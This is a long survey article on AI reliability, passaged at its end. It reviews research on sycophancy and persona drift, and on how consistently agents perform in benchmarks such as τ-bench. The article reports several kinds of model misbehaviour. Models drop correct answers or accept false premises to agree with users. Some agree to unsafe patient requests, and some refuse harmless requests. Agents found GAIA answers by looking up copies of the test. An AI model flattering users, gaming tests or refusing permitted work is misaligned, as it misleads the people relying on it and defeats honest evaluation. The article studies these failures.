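|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 56% | 15% | 92% |
| GPT-4o | 30% | 35% | 92% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 33% | 33% | 82% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 28% | 46% | 74% |
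| Llama 70B | 29% | 46% | 90% |
| Llama 8B | 48% | 29% | 58% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 12% | 48% | 84% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 21% | 46% | 79% |

GPT-5.2, the strongest model, kept its abstention most often. In the Llama and Gemma families, the larger model abstained less often than the smaller one, but in the Qwen 2.5 family it abstained more often. The claim that abstention gets harder with size is therefore unproven, though it's fair to say that size doesn't reliably make it easier.

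When the user suggested the right answer, Llama 8B did not switch to it 42% of the time, even though it looks like the most dependable open model in the first column. Llama 70B switches more often in general and distinguishes better between right and wrong suggestions. Its switching rates for the two differ by 45 percentage points, compared with 29 for Llama 8B.

This gap shows the clearest benefit of size in the experiment. In the Llama, Qwen 2.5 and Gemma families, it widened with every increase in size on all three question sets, except between Gemma's 12 and 27 billion parameter models on MedMCQA. For Qwen 2.5, it averaged 10 points at 1.5 billion parameters, 17 at 3 billion, 28 at 7 billion and 49 at 72 billion. Larger models probably contain more medical knowledge, which would be enough to explain the trend. The comparison is slightly uneven because each model's rates cover only the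 questions on which it initially abstained correctly.

Guo and colleagues use the term "blind switching" for adopting right and wrong suggestions at nearly the same rate, and say that most of the models they tested tend towards it. The term fits the three doubtful Qwen3 models and the models with about a billion parameters well, but not GPT-5.2, which adopted the right answer about 90% of the time and wrong suggestions 4% to 21% of the time. GPT-4o adopted far too many wrong suggestions on the JAMA cases (53%), but it adopted 94% of right ones.

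### Users who keep disagreeing

Many real users do more than offer an alternative. Hong, Byun and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Sycophancy of Language Models in Multi-turn Dialogues*, present SYCON-Bench, a test in which the user disagrees for several turns in a row. It has three settings:

- **Debate.** The model receives a position to defend on one of 100 controversial questions. The user repeats the same sentence of disagreement every time and never gives a reason.
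- **Stereotypes.** The user asks a question that takes a stereotype for granted, then defends it with personal experience, other people's experience, a study or news report, and finally the suggestion that the trait is innate.
- **False premises.** The user asks a question that rests on a factual mistake and keeps insisting on the mistake.

GPT-4o judges each of the model's five replies. The main measure is the average number of replies the model gives before one fails to hold the expected position. In a debate, a neutral reply also counts as a failure.

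| | Debate | Stereotypes | False premises |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.83 | 0.72 | 1.93 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 3.65 | 1.14 | 2.31 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 4.90 | 1.32 | 2.35 |
| Llama 8B | 2.44 | 0.85 | 1.45 |
| Llama 70B | 4.85 | 1.39 | 1.90 |

Larger models did better in every setting. The improvement was very large in debates, where the largest Qwen model almost never gave in to the user. In the other two settings, even the largest models usually gave in by the third reply.

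The debate setting may exaggerate the effect of size on sycophancy because the model is told to keep its position. A model that follows instructions well will score highly even if it would give in to a user who disagreed in an ordinary conversation. Size made less difference in the other two settings, where the model has no position to defend.

Rewording the prompt also produced much of the improvement that extra parameters did. When Hong and colleagues told Qwen 2.5 7B to answer as a person called Andrew, it held its position in debates for 4.02 replies, compared with 0.83 under the standard prompt. Telling it to ignore the user's opinion raised the figure only to 1.32. Neither instruction made a clear difference with false premises.

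Reasoning models generally took longer to give in to users. DeepSeek-R1 did better than DeepSeek-V3, a model of the same size without the reasoning training, in all three settings, with the largest gap for stereotypes (2.72 against 1.99). Ordinary chat models tended to accept the user's assumption at once, while the reasoning models did so gradually, after several paragraphs of balanced argument.

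A model might accept a false premise because it doesn't know the premise is false. Hong and colleagues took the cases in which a model had failed to correct the user and asked it directly whether the premise was true. Depending on the model, 51% to 75% of the answers were correct, which they interpreted as a sign that the models had the knowledge and suppressed it. But guessing would get half of these true-or-false questions right, so while the 75% result supports their interpretation, the 51% result could equally come from a model that didn't know the answers.

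*FIGS* (2026) makes the more basic criticism that SYCON-Bench's user never gives the model a valid reason to change its position, so any change counts as a failure and a model that never changed its position would get full marks. *SPINE* (2026) objects that earlier tests were short or followed a script. Its conversations last up to 25 turns, and it generates each new challenge in response to the model's previous reply.

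### Patients who doubt the diagnosis

A user who openly doubts an answer can get a model to change it far more often than one who just mentions an alternative. In *The Doctor Will Agree With You Now*, Kim, Luo and colleagues (2026) tested ten commercial models on 897 clinical cases to diagnose and 1,000 yes/no/maybe questions about research abstracts. After each answer, the user objects four times, first expressing mild confusion, then repeating a claim, then giving a personal counterexample, and finally doubting whether one should trust an AI at all.

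Resistance measures the share of answers that the model has kept up to a given objection. It resembles the survival score of Guo and colleagues but starts from the model's first answer, whether right or wrong.

| | Diagnoses kept after four objections | Yes/no/maybe answers kept |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 81.3% | 49.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.9% | 35.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 94.2% | 38.5% |
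| GPT-5 | 83.3% | 17.4% |
| o4-mini | 83.8% | 14.8% |
| GPT-4o | 38.6% | 7.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 16.1% | 15.5% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 4.7% | 14.3% |

A model's developer predicts these results better than the size its name suggests. Gemini 2.5 Flash did about as well as Gemini 2.5 Pro. Claude Sonnet kept more diagnoses than Claude Haiku, but both kept far fewer than every Google model. A newer generation did not always help either. Gemini 3 Pro kept fewer diagnoses than its predecessor but more of the short answers. Kim and colleagues conclude that sycophancy arises from basic training choices, not just from scale or architecture.

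The Claude results call for some caution. The researchers limited Claude's replies to 300 tokens, left its extended thinking off, and rewrote the prompts for the research questions because Claude had refused the original ones. The measured rate of changed answers also depends on the judge. OpenAI's o4-mini wrote the objections and decided whether an answer had changed. When Gemini 2.5 Pro judged 500 of the cases instead, all the models appeared to change their answers less often, though the ranking of the three developers stayed the same.

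On the research questions, most models were more likely to abandon a correct answer than an incorrect one. GPT-5 changed 88% of its correct answers and 68% of its incorrect ones. GPT-4.1 kept 2.5% of its correct answers and about five times that share of its incorrect ones. Kim and colleagues interpret this as greater confidence in wrong answers, but hedging could produce the same pattern. They noticed that the OpenAI models tended to choose "maybe" and stay with it, which is hard for a user to argue against. If many of those "maybe" answers were wrong, the models would keep incorrect answers more often without being more confident in them.

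*MedPRESS* (2026) reports a similar problem in 600 five-turn dialogues in which patients press for a treatment or defend their own ideas about their health. Models often agreed to unsafe requests, and changing the prompt only partly prevented this.

### Correcting a mistake without giving up a right answer

A fair test has to question a model's wrong answers as well as its right ones. *Talking to a Know-It-All GPT or a Second-Guesser Claude?* (Lachenmaier, Bultmann and Zarrieß, 2026) does this with about 5,100 maths word problems, roughly half of which have no answer because the text is missing information or makes no sense. After the model replies, the user asks "Are you sure?", asks whether the specific answer is correct, or suggests 36 instead, which is wrong for every question.

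GPT-4o and Microsoft's Phi-4 rarely changed their answers. On the solvable problems, GPT-4o kept over 99% of its correct answers, but it also kept more than 70% of its incorrect ones, and both models corrected only about 5% to 10% of their mistakes. A version of Llama 70B that DeepSeek had trained to imitate its R1 reasoning model changed its answers more often. It corrected 62% to 70% of its mistakes, but kept only 57% to 69% of its correct answers.

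Since that model started with 95% correct, constant questioning did far more harm than good on these problems. By these rates, its accuracy should have fallen to about 62%, but an appendix to the paper gives 37%, so the size of the drop is uncertain. On the problems without an answer, constant questioning raised its accuracy from 18% to 54%.

Claude Sonnet 4.5 came closest to the ideal on solvable problems. It kept 98% of its correct answers and corrected 12% to 24% of its mistakes, though it made only about 50. On problems without an answer, the user swayed it much more easily. It answered "36" 1,127 times after the user suggested that number, around 200 times as often as after the other two questions. GPT-4o showed no such tendency.

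Lachenmaier and colleagues did not compare models of different sizes within a family, and the larger of their five models were not consistently harder to sway. The smallest, Mistral 7B, was easy to sway, but so was the 70-billion-parameter DeepSeek model. Phi-4, with 14 billion parameters, was about as firm as GPT-4o. The DeepSeek result also shows that reasoning training doesn't always make a model firmer under questioning, despite what SYCON-Bench suggests.

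### Whether training for approval is to blame

Guo and colleagues suspect that the cause is preference training. After a model has learned to predict text, developers usually have people compare pairs of replies, then train the model to produce the kind they prefer. If people tend to prefer replies that agree with them, this training rewards agreement. Developers train models of every size this way, which would explain why even large models sometimes accept a user's wrong answer to a question they can answer correctly. Guo and colleagues used only models that had already had this training, so they did not test the explanation.

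SYCON-Bench offers more direct evidence, since Hong and colleagues also tested several models in their *base* form, before any training as an assistant. In debates, the base version of Llama 8B kept its position after the first disagreement 94% of the time, compared with 45% for the assistant version. For Qwen 2.5 7B, the figures were 71% and 15%. Among larger models, the difference almost disappeared for Llama 70B (100% base, 99% assistant) and Qwen 2.5 14B (100% base, 98% assistant), and it reversed for Qwen 2.5 72B (89% base, 100% assistant).

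If assistant training does make models give in more easily, larger size seems to offset most of that harm in debates. It did not for stereotypes, where the base versions of both the small and the large Qwen and Llama models held out longer than the assistant versions. The exception was Gemma, whose assistant version lasted twice as long as its base version. With false premises, the researchers found no clear difference between base and assistant versions.

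These comparisons have two weaknesses. Base models tended to repeat the same output from the second turn onwards, so some of their apparent firmness may be repetition. Also, training as an assistant usually includes example conversations written by people or other models as well as preference ratings, and the comparisons cannot separate the effects of the two.

A better experiment changes one thing in the training and measures the result. *Why LLMs Give In* (2026) cites one such study, by Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher in *Nature*, which reports that training language models to be warm can make them less accurate and more sycophantic. All the major developers train their assistants on human preferences in some form, yet Kim and colleagues found large differences between Gemini and Claude, which suggests that the outcome depends on how a developer carries out the training.

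## Roles, instructions and consistency over long conversations

Many products give the model an instruction at the start, such as to act as a tutor who asks questions instead of giving answers, and rely on the model to follow it throughout the conversation. *Drift* is gradual movement away from such a role or instruction as the conversation gets longer. Unlike yielding to wrong suggestions, it happens without any encouragement from the user.

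### Eight characters and a hundred rounds

Luz de Araujo, Hedderich and colleagues (2025), in *Persistent Personas?*, assigned models eight fictional characters, including the boastful hunter Gaston, the vampire Lestat de Lioncourt and the computer HAL 9000. An opening message described the character and instructed the model not to reveal that it was an AI. They tested Gemma 3 (4 and 27 billion parameters), Qwen3 (4 and 30 billion), Nvidia's Llama-Nemotron (8 and 49 billion) and Gemini 2.5 Flash. They also ran each model without a role as a baseline.

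Each dialogue lasts just over 100 rounds, longer than 99.99% of the conversations in WildChat, a collection of real chats with ChatGPT. In half the dialogues, the user interviews the character about its childhood, hobbies and goals. In the other half, the user makes ordinary requests taken from real conversations, such as a shortbread recipe or a four-day trip to Lyon. The user's messages are the same for every model, and each dialogue runs twice, with the messages in a different order each time.

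Luz de Araujo and colleagues cut each finished dialogue at ten points about 11 rounds apart, from no history to the full dialogue, and asked the same test questions after each one. Because the questions are the same, any change in the score must come from the history. Scoring the replies during the dialogue would confuse length with difficulty, since the request at round 90 may be harder to answer in character than the one at round 5. The history includes the model's own out-of-character replies, so self-conditioning may contribute to the change as well as length.

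The test questions cover the character's life and expertise, its personality, general tasks such as converting a number to binary, precise constraints on the form of an answer (IFBench), and 450 requests that are harmful or only sound harmful (XSTest). One of the harmless requests asks how to kill a Python script. A program checks whether answers meet the constraints, and a judge model scores everything else. One of the researchers rated a sample by hand and agreed with the judge on 98% of refusals but on only 58% of the choices between two answers to a general task, where guessing would give about 50%. The findings about refusals are therefore much more trustworthy than those about the quality of general answers.

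### The role fades and the default returns

Models stayed in character less and less as the dialogues went on. The decline became significant only in the final rounds of the interviews, but by round 7 in the dialogues made up of ordinary requests, where the models never recovered. Answers to questions about the character also got worse, by a similar amount in both kinds of dialogue.

The models' personality scores moved away from the character's and towards those of the baseline, the same model without a role, rather than changing randomly. After the full dialogue, their answers also contained 41% fewer of the word patterns that distinguish a character's answers from the baseline's, such as "magnificent" for Gaston.

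The effects on other abilities fit this return to default behaviour:

- **General tasks.** Models with a role initially gave worse answers than models without one. Over an interview, they caught up. In the dialogues of ordinary requests, answers improved at first and then got worse, both with and without a role.
- **Precise constraints.** Models with a role usually did worse than the baseline. Accuracy fell steadily in the dialogues of ordinary requests, though most of the differences from the start were not statistically significant.
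- **Harmful requests.** Models with a role complied more often at first, then refused more as the dialogue went on. With no history, Gemma 3 27B playing Lestat answered a question about the most painful way to kill someone. After 102 rounds it refused.
- **Harmless requests.** Refusals became more common in interviews and less common in the other dialogues. After 102 rounds in another role, the same Gemma model refused to help stage a massacre for a television show.

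Every conversation fit within the model's context window, so the opening description of the role was still in the input at the end. The larger Nemotron model came closest to its limit, with its longest dialogue using 96,000 of 131,000 tokens.

A common explanation is that the role description loses influence as more text follows it. *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (2026) traces this idea, known as attention decay, to research from 2024 that treated it as a hypothesis. Attention decay can't be the whole explanation here, because when Luz de Araujo and colleagues compared dialogues with equal numbers of tokens, models still lost more of their role when answering ordinary requests than when being interviewed. The subject of the conversation matters as well as its length. Interview questions keep prompting the model to answer in character, while a request for a recipe prompts its usual kind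 of answer.

### What a step up in size changes

Within each family, the larger model usually lost less of its role. To estimate how much less, Luz de Araujo and colleagues fitted a regression of the form

*D* = *a* + *b* × *size* + *u* + *e*

*D* is the score after the full dialogue minus the score at the start, *u* allows each combination of character and model family to have its own typical change, and *e* is the remaining error. Size has only three levels, from lowest to highest: the smallest model in each open family, the largest model in each open family, and Gemini. The coefficient *b* is the change in *D* for each level up in size, apparently in points out of 100.

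| Measure | *b* | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Staying in character during the dialogue | 13.76 | 5.37 to 22.15 |
| Questions about the character | 17.90 | 12.86 to 22.95 |
| Error in the character's personality (lower is better) | −4.61 | −8.56 to −0.65 |
| General tasks | −4.20 | −7.70 to −0.72 |
| Precise constraints | 0.98 | −0.13 to 2.09 |
| Refusing harmful requests | −8.75 | −13.57 to −3.93 |
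| Refusing harmless requests | −2.73 | −7.54 to 2.08 |

The first three rows show that larger models keep the role better, and all three effects are statistically significant. But the largest models still lost a significant amount, and they too lost more in dialogues of ordinary requests.

Scores on general tasks and harmful requests tended to rise as the role faded. The figures for both are negative because scores rose less in larger models, not because larger models got worse. Larger models may have kept more of the role, or they may have had less to regain. In a second regression, the gap between models with and without a role shrank by 8.90 points per step on general tasks and by 1.48 on precise constraints.

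The direction of the effect is more certain than its size. Each open family has only two models, too few to tell whether the benefit levels off. Gemini is the only model in its family and its parameter count is unknown, so placing it at the top of the scale is an assumption. The open pairs are not perfectly matched either, since the two Nemotron models come from different releases of Llama and the larger Qwen3 uses only about 3 billion of its 30 billion parameters for each token.

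Shorter replies do not explain why the larger models did better. In the Gemma and Nemotron families, the larger model's longest dialogue was longer than the smaller model's, and the longest dialogues of the two Qwen3 models were about the same length.

### When larger models change more

Choi, Hong and colleagues (2024) seem to reach the opposite conclusion in *Examining Identity Drift in Conversations of LLM Agents*. They had two copies of a model discuss 36 personal questions from a psychology experiment on how people become close. After 12, 24 and 36 questions, the model filled in 14 questionnaires measuring 40 traits, from extraversion to how it rates its partner as a friend. They counted a trait as stable if its score did not change significantly between these points.

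| Stable traits out of 40 | Smallest model | Middle model | Largest model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 (8B, 70B, 405B) | 23 | 6 | 7 |
| Mixtral (8x7B, 8x22B) | 27 | – | 19 |
| Qwen 2 (7B, 72B) | 20 | – | 16 |

Choi and colleagues conclude that larger models drift more. The smallest model was the most stable in every family they tested, though Llama was no less stable at 405 billion parameters than at 70 billion.

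But none of these models was given a role. The small ones often replied that, as an AI, they had no regrets or childhood memories. The large ones made up a past, with relationships and painful moments, and built on it in later answers. A model that keeps repeating that it is an AI has little identity that could change. Choi and colleagues note that the small models were explaining the topics and not really taking part in the conversation.

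This difference could reconcile the two results. *Persistent Personas?* counts a return to the default as a failure, while this experiment counts staying with the default as stability. A small model that soon falls back on "as an AI" would do badly on the first test and well on the second.

A model's consistency also depends on its conversation partner. Choi's models received replies from a copy of themselves, so details invented by one copy could influence the other. Luz de Araujo and colleagues criticise such designs for mixing the effect of conversation length with the effect of two models interacting, and they avoid the problem by fixing the user's messages. *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (2026) cites a 2024 experiment by Kenneth Li and colleagues in which Llama 2 70B drifted significantly within eight rounds of talking to itself.

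Choi and colleagues also gave roles to the two models they considered least stable. Llama 405B went from 7 stable traits to 16 with outgoing, goal-oriented characters and to 10 with emotionally sensitive ones. GPT-4o went from 5 to 2 with the outgoing characters and to 6 with the sensitive ones. Some of Llama's improvement may be due to the smaller sample, because these tests used 10 conversations per type of character instead of 20, which makes real changes harder to detect. The small models were not given roles, so these tests don't show whether size helps a model keep one.

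A direct test would take several sizes of one model family and run each, with and without a role, against both fixed user messages and a copy of itself. Until someone does this, *Persistent Personas?* is the better guide for products that assign a role, because their users are normally people, not copies of the model.

### Drift from the default assistant

Models may return to their default behaviour when a role fades, but Ding, Yu and colleagues (2026) found in *ContextEcho* that models without a role often drift away from that default. They took a real programming session of 1,242 user turns, copied the history at 12 points, and asked 23 models unrelated questions after each copy. For example, a model might say in a fresh chat that it has no favourite programming language, but name Python and explain why when given the session history.

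A judge rated the replies from 0 (drifted) to 3 (fully like the usual assistant). For 17 of the 23 models, the score was at least 0.30 points lower after the programming history than after meaningless filler of the same length. Neither model family nor reasoning level predicted the change well, and Ding and colleagues do not analyse parameter counts.

The filler comparison shows that length alone did not cause the change. The change also appeared at the earliest point measured and did not grow steadily afterwards, so "drift" may be the wrong word. But the paper says the history was about 30,000 characters long. If that was the limit at every point, later histories were no longer than early ones, and the experiment could not have detected an effect that grows with length.

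The subject of the conversation also seems to matter. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) measured activity inside three models during simulated conversations of up to 15 turns. The models stayed close to their usual assistant behaviour in conversations about coding or writing, but moved far from it in therapy-like conversations and philosophical ones about AI. This does not fit easily with Ding's result for programming sessions, but the two studies measure different things, and a model could write code normally but answer questions about itself unusually.

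### Details that users mention once

Users also set conditions during a conversation, often in passing. Ye, Tao and colleagues (2026), in *Hy-MultiTurn*, studied failed conversations from a large Chinese chatbot and found six recurring problems:

- The model forgets a minor detail. A user mentions cat hair on the couch, asks for flowers dozens of turns later, and gets lilies, which are toxic to cats.
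- It misses some of the requirements that have built up, for example when a recipe has changed several times.
- It uses an outdated value, such as a price that the user has since changed back.
- It picks the wrong items when several conditions apply at once.
- It acts too early, for instance by writing a plan to quarantine a batch of medicine before any of the agreed triggers has occurred.
- It takes "it" to mean something recent when the user means something much earlier.

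To check this list, the team examined another 1,875 conversations that a filter had marked as likely to contain problems. The model had made a substantive mistake in 1,354 of them, and in 643 of these (47.5%) the mistake fitted one of the six types. Most of the other mistakes were hallucinations, tool failures, gaps in specialist knowledge or wrong refusals. Because of the filter, these figures do not measure how often ordinary conversations fail.

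The researchers then wrote 209 new tasks in Chinese, each 12 to 76 turns long, and tested 22 model configurations. The best, GPT-5.5, met every requirement in only 41.1% of its responses. The researchers had chosen the tasks from 1,340 candidates partly because they were difficult, so models should do better in everyday conversations.

Ye and colleagues do not compare models by parameter count. The closest substitute is a comparison of DeepSeek V4 Pro and Flash, both with reasoning on. Pro is larger, but the two may also differ in other ways. All scores except those in the last row include partial credit.

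| | DeepSeek V4 Flash | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Remembering a minor detail | 19.2 | 34.0 |
| Meeting accumulated requirements | 60.2 | 63.6 |
| Using the latest values | 66.9 | 71.4 |
| Picking the right items | 68.8 | 71.2 |
| Not acting too early | 53.2 | 52.9 |
| Understanding a distant reference | 27.2 | 41.5 |
| Every requirement met | 12.9 | 17.4 |

Pro did much better when it needed something from far back in the conversation, but it was no better at avoiding acting too early. Reasoning was similarly uneven. In the five models tested with and without it, reasoning raised the overall score by 7 to 14 points but changed the score for not acting too early by between −1.4 and +2.6 points. All 22 configurations scored between 50 and 65 on that measure, and Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, which had the lowest overall score, beat several much stronger models. Longer reasoning and better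 memory evidently don't stop a model from producing a plan too early when the user asks for one.

The tasks have no single-message version, so the results don't show how much of the difficulty comes from the conversation. In a side experiment, though, the researchers changed which earlier messages the model received. Keeping the model's own replies helped it remember minor details, while removing them helped it use the latest values. For example, after the user changed prices, Gemini 3.1 Pro repeated the old ones from its own earlier replies.

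### Small models that speak before they know the answer

A voice assistant has to start talking almost at once, often before a large model has finished working out the answer. In the 2026 revision of *Thinking While Speaking*, Srinivas, Englhardt and colleagues therefore have a small model, the Talker, speak to the user and fill the pauses while a large model, the Reasoner, sends it facts as they become available. They trained seven Talkers with 135 million to 1.7 billion parameters.

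One test used dialogues averaging 13.5 turns, in which people book hotels, trains and restaurants. Larger Talkers conveyed more of the supplied facts, distorted them less and were more helpful, but they contradicted those facts more often in the phrases they spoke while waiting. In simple conversations of three or four turns, size made no significant difference to any of these measures.

A larger Talker may say something more specific than "let me check" while it waits, and a more specific statement is more likely to turn out wrong. But Srinivas and colleagues found no consistent pattern across model families. On single questions, contradictions became less common with size in the SmolLM2 family and more common in Gemma 3.

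These results are more about consistency within a turn than over a whole conversation. The measure compares filler phrases with facts that arrive moments later, and each Talker had only the previous turn as history. The models are also far smaller than those in the role-playing experiments, so the rise in contradictions is not good evidence that larger chat models contradict themselves more.

### Safeguards in long conversations

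The models in *Persistent Personas?* refused more harmful requests as the dialogue went on, but OpenAI has seen the opposite in real use. Its *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) acknowledges that ChatGPT's safeguards work more reliably in short exchanges and that parts of the safety training may degrade in long ones. For example, ChatGPT may correctly mention a suicide hotline when a user first talks about suicide, but after many more messages it may give an answer that its safeguards should prevent.

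Both observations can be true. In the role-playing test, the character made the model less cautious at the start, and the model became more cautious as the character faded. The harmful request also came suddenly, after a long conversation about something else. OpenAI describes conversations in which the danger is part of the subject throughout. These resemble the therapy-like conversations in which *The Assistant Axis* found the most drift. A model that passes a safety test after a hundred harmless rounds may therefore still respond unsafely to a user in distress.

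OpenAI has since reported progress, though only from its own tests. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT safeguards for mental health conversations*, the company reported that an updated GPT-5 was over 95% reliable in longer, more challenging conversations. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) reports that further updates improved safe responses in long conversations by 50% for suicide and self-harm and by 16% for harm to others. The company credits new policies and training for these gains and does not mention a larger model. It also gives no starting rates, so a 50% improvement could mean a rise from 20% to 30% or from 60% to 90%.

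## Agents run repeatedly and for hours

A chat model that drifts out of its role may only annoy its user, but an agent with access to a company's systems can refund the wrong amount or delete a file. A business that uses such an agent needs it to succeed every time, or at least to fail predictably. Average scores on agent tests have risen quickly. To find out whether reliability has risen too, researchers run agents on the same task several times or give them work that would take a person hours.

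### Succeeding eight times out of eight

*τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) proposed a measure called pass^k, the probability that an agent succeeds in all of *k* independent runs of a task, averaged over tasks. The older measure, pass@k, is the probability that it succeeds in at least one of them. Pass@k suits programming, where a developer can test several versions and keep the one that works, but not customer service, where a customer whose flight the agent wrongly cancelled isn't helped by its success in another run.

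An agent that solves a task 90% of the time will solve it eight times running only 43% of the time (0.9⁸ ≈ 0.430). But an average of 90% over a whole benchmark can go with any pass^8 from 43% to 90%, depending on which tasks the agent fails:

| Results on 100 tasks | Average | pass^8 |
|---|---|---|
| Solves every task in 90% of runs | 90% | 43% |
| Always solves 80 tasks, solves 20 half the time | 90% | 80% |
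| Always solves 90 tasks, never solves 10 | 90% | 90% |

If researchers run a task *n* times and the agent succeeds *c* times, the estimate of pass^k for that task is

(number of ways to choose *k* runs from the *c* successes) / (number of ways to choose *k* runs from all *n*)

If an agent succeeds in nine of ten runs, 9 of the 45 possible sets of eight runs contain no failure, so the estimate is 20%. That is low for a task with a true success rate of 90%, but an agent with that rate will also succeed in all ten runs about 35% of the time, which gives an estimate of 100%. Over many such tasks, the estimates average 43%. The method needs at least *k* runs per task, so high values of *k* require many runs.

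A higher pass^k doesn't necessarily mean fewer failures. If all kinds of request are equally common, an agent with a 90% average will fail about ten customers in every hundred in every row of the table. But the failures in the last row are predictable, so the company can hand those requests to its staff.

### A customer, a database and a rulebook

In τ-bench, the agent works for an online shop or an airline. It has rules to follow and software tools for reading and changing the company's records. GPT-4 plays the customer. The benchmark has 115 shop tasks and 50 airline tasks.

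In one task, a customer named Mei Davis wants to return a water bottle and exchange a pet bed and an office chair for the cheapest versions. The shop's rules allow only one return or exchange per order. If she can't do both, she wants whichever saves her more money and wants to know both amounts. The agent succeeds if it records the return, makes no other change and tells her both amounts, 54.04 and 41.64.

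A program checks the answers and compares the final database with the only correct one, so the agent can take any series of actions that produces it. This is fairer than requiring a fixed series, but it can miss some mistakes. For example, the rules require the agent to ask Mei to confirm before it returns the bottle, but an agent could skip that step and still pass.

GPT-4o had the best results in 2024, succeeding in 61.2% of runs on shop tasks and 35.2% on airline tasks. Its pass^8 on the shop tasks, the chance of succeeding in all eight runs of the same task, was below 25%. This figure would have been about 2% if the model had been equally likely to succeed at every task, and 61% if it had always succeeded at some tasks and always failed the rest. It was therefore reliable on some tasks but inconsistent on many others. Some of this variation came from the simulated customer, since Yao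 and colleagues set the agent's temperature to 0 and the customer's to 1.

The comparison by size gives only average scores. In Anthropic's Claude 3 family, Opus scored 39.5%, Sonnet 27.0% and Haiku 16.7%, which matches the order of size their names suggest. But Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash scored higher than Gemini 1.5 Pro (21.7% against 17.9%).

Yao and colleagues also removed the rules from the agent's instructions. On airline tasks, GPT-4o fell from 33.2% to 10.8%, while the older GPT-3.5 fell only from 10.8% to 9.6%, so nearly all of GPT-4o's advantage over GPT-3.5 on these tasks depended on having the rules. On the shop tasks, where the rules are closer to common sense, GPT-4o lost only 4.4 points.

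According to *MUA-RL* (2025), τ²-bench extends the original benchmark with 114 telecoms tasks in which the customer can also use tools, as in real technical support. *CAST* (2026), which presents a method for training more reliable agents, uses pass^k on the original benchmark and on τ-trait, a version with more varied customer personalities and new tasks in telecoms and telehealth.

Cuadron and colleagues found errors in 24 of the 50 original airline tasks, so scores on those tasks also need careful interpretation. If a task's answer key is wrong, even an excellent agent will fail the task every time. These failures lower the agent's average score and cap its pass^k, and they can also make the agent look more consistent than it is.

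### Fifteen models, five runs per task

In their 2026 study of agent reliability, Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on the 26 airline tasks without known errors and on 165 GAIA tasks, which require web searches and files. The models range from GPT-4 Turbo to GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, counting GPT-5.2 twice because they ran it with two reasoning settings. Each model ran every task five times.

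The study has twelve measures in four groups:

- **Consistency.** Whether repeated runs have the same outcome, use the same actions in the same order, and cost about the same.
- **Robustness.** How much accuracy the agent keeps when tools fail, data formats change, or the user words the request differently.
- **Predictability.** Whether the agent's stated confidence matches its success rate and is higher for the tasks it gets right.
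- **Safety.** How often the agent breaks a rule and how much harm this could do.

Rabanser and colleagues calculate an agent's overall reliability by averaging its scores for consistency, robustness and predictability. They report safety separately because an average could hide a rare but catastrophic failure.

Over 24 months of releases, accuracy rose steadily but reliability improved only slightly, with moderate gains on τ-bench and almost none on GAIA. According to Princeton University's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, which publishes the study's results, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were no more reliable on GAIA than the models they replaced, although the newest models were noticeably more accurate. These comparisons are between model generations, so they don't show the effect of size.

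The tracker's scores help explain the slow progress. The next table lists five of its 15 agents in order of accuracy. Overall reliability also includes the consistency of actions and costs.

| Accuracy | Outcome consistency | Predictability | Robustness | Overall reliability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16.7% | 0.80 | 0.43 | 0.92 | 0.69 |
| 27.6% | 0.69 | 0.59 | 0.93 | 0.76 |
| 50.3% | 0.55 | 0.71 | 0.99 | 0.80 |
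| 66.5% | 0.69 | 0.79 | 0.95 | 0.84 |
| 80.0% | 0.85 | 0.81 | 0.97 | 0.85 |

About four fifths of the difference in overall reliability between the least and most accurate agents comes from predictability. Rabanser and colleagues calculate predictability as

1 − average of (confidence − outcome)²

where the outcome is 1 for success and 0 for failure. An agent that always claimed to be 100% certain would have an error of 0 on each success and 1 on each failure, so its predictability would equal its accuracy. The agent with 80.0% accuracy scored 0.81, hardly better than if it had claimed certainty every time. Rabanser and colleagues intended their measures to be independent of accuracy, but some of the small rise in reliability probably follows from the rise in accuracy.

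The overall reliability score also has less room to rise than accuracy does, because robustness makes up a third of it and was already above 0.9 for most agents, including the weakest. Comparing how fast the two scores rise therefore exaggerates how far reliability lags. Outcome consistency is more informative, because many agents that can solve a task still fail it on some runs.

Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan give some reasons why they might be wrong in *New Paper*, a summary of an earlier version with 14 models. If reliability kept rising in a straight line, agents would be fully reliable in about three years. The researchers doubt this, because they expect going from 99% to 99.9% to be about as hard as from 90% to 99%. For unsupervised, high-stakes work, they would want 99.9% to 99.999% accuracy before they stopped worrying about consistency.

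### Are smaller models more consistent?

Robustness, safety and the match between confidence and success generally improved with model size, but smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that larger models have more ways to solve a task, so their runs vary more.

Consistent failure could also explain this, since a task that an agent fails every time counts as perfectly consistent, and weak models have many such tasks. In the table, the agent with 16.7% accuracy has an outcome consistency of 0.80. That is higher than the score of any of the ten agents with accuracies between 27% and 72%, and only the four most accurate agents scored higher. A fairer test would compare a small and a large model only on tasks that both solve at least once.

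The size groups also mix generations. The small models include Claude 3 Haiku and GPT-4o mini from 2024 as well as Gemini 3.5 Flash from 2026, so some of the apparent effect of size may be due to generation.

Reasoning models were generally more reliable than others, but their reliability rose more slowly than their accuracy. They were not significantly more consistent on τ-bench or more predictable on GAIA.

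Agents tended to choose similar kinds of action on each run but perform them in a different order. They handled tool failures well, but rewording a request could lower their accuracy considerably, especially on GAIA. On τ-bench, most agents' confidence didn't distinguish the tasks they got right from those they got wrong, so a company couldn't use it to decide which cases a person should check. Only Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.7 were somewhat better at making this distinction.

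The study's final version corrects its measure of outcome consistency, which had wrongly scored any task whose runs disagreed as zero. The range of 30% to 75% in the earlier summary therefore cannot be compared with the figures here. The researchers also blocked several ways agents could find GAIA's answers, such as looking up copies of the test online.

### One wrong call in a dialogue

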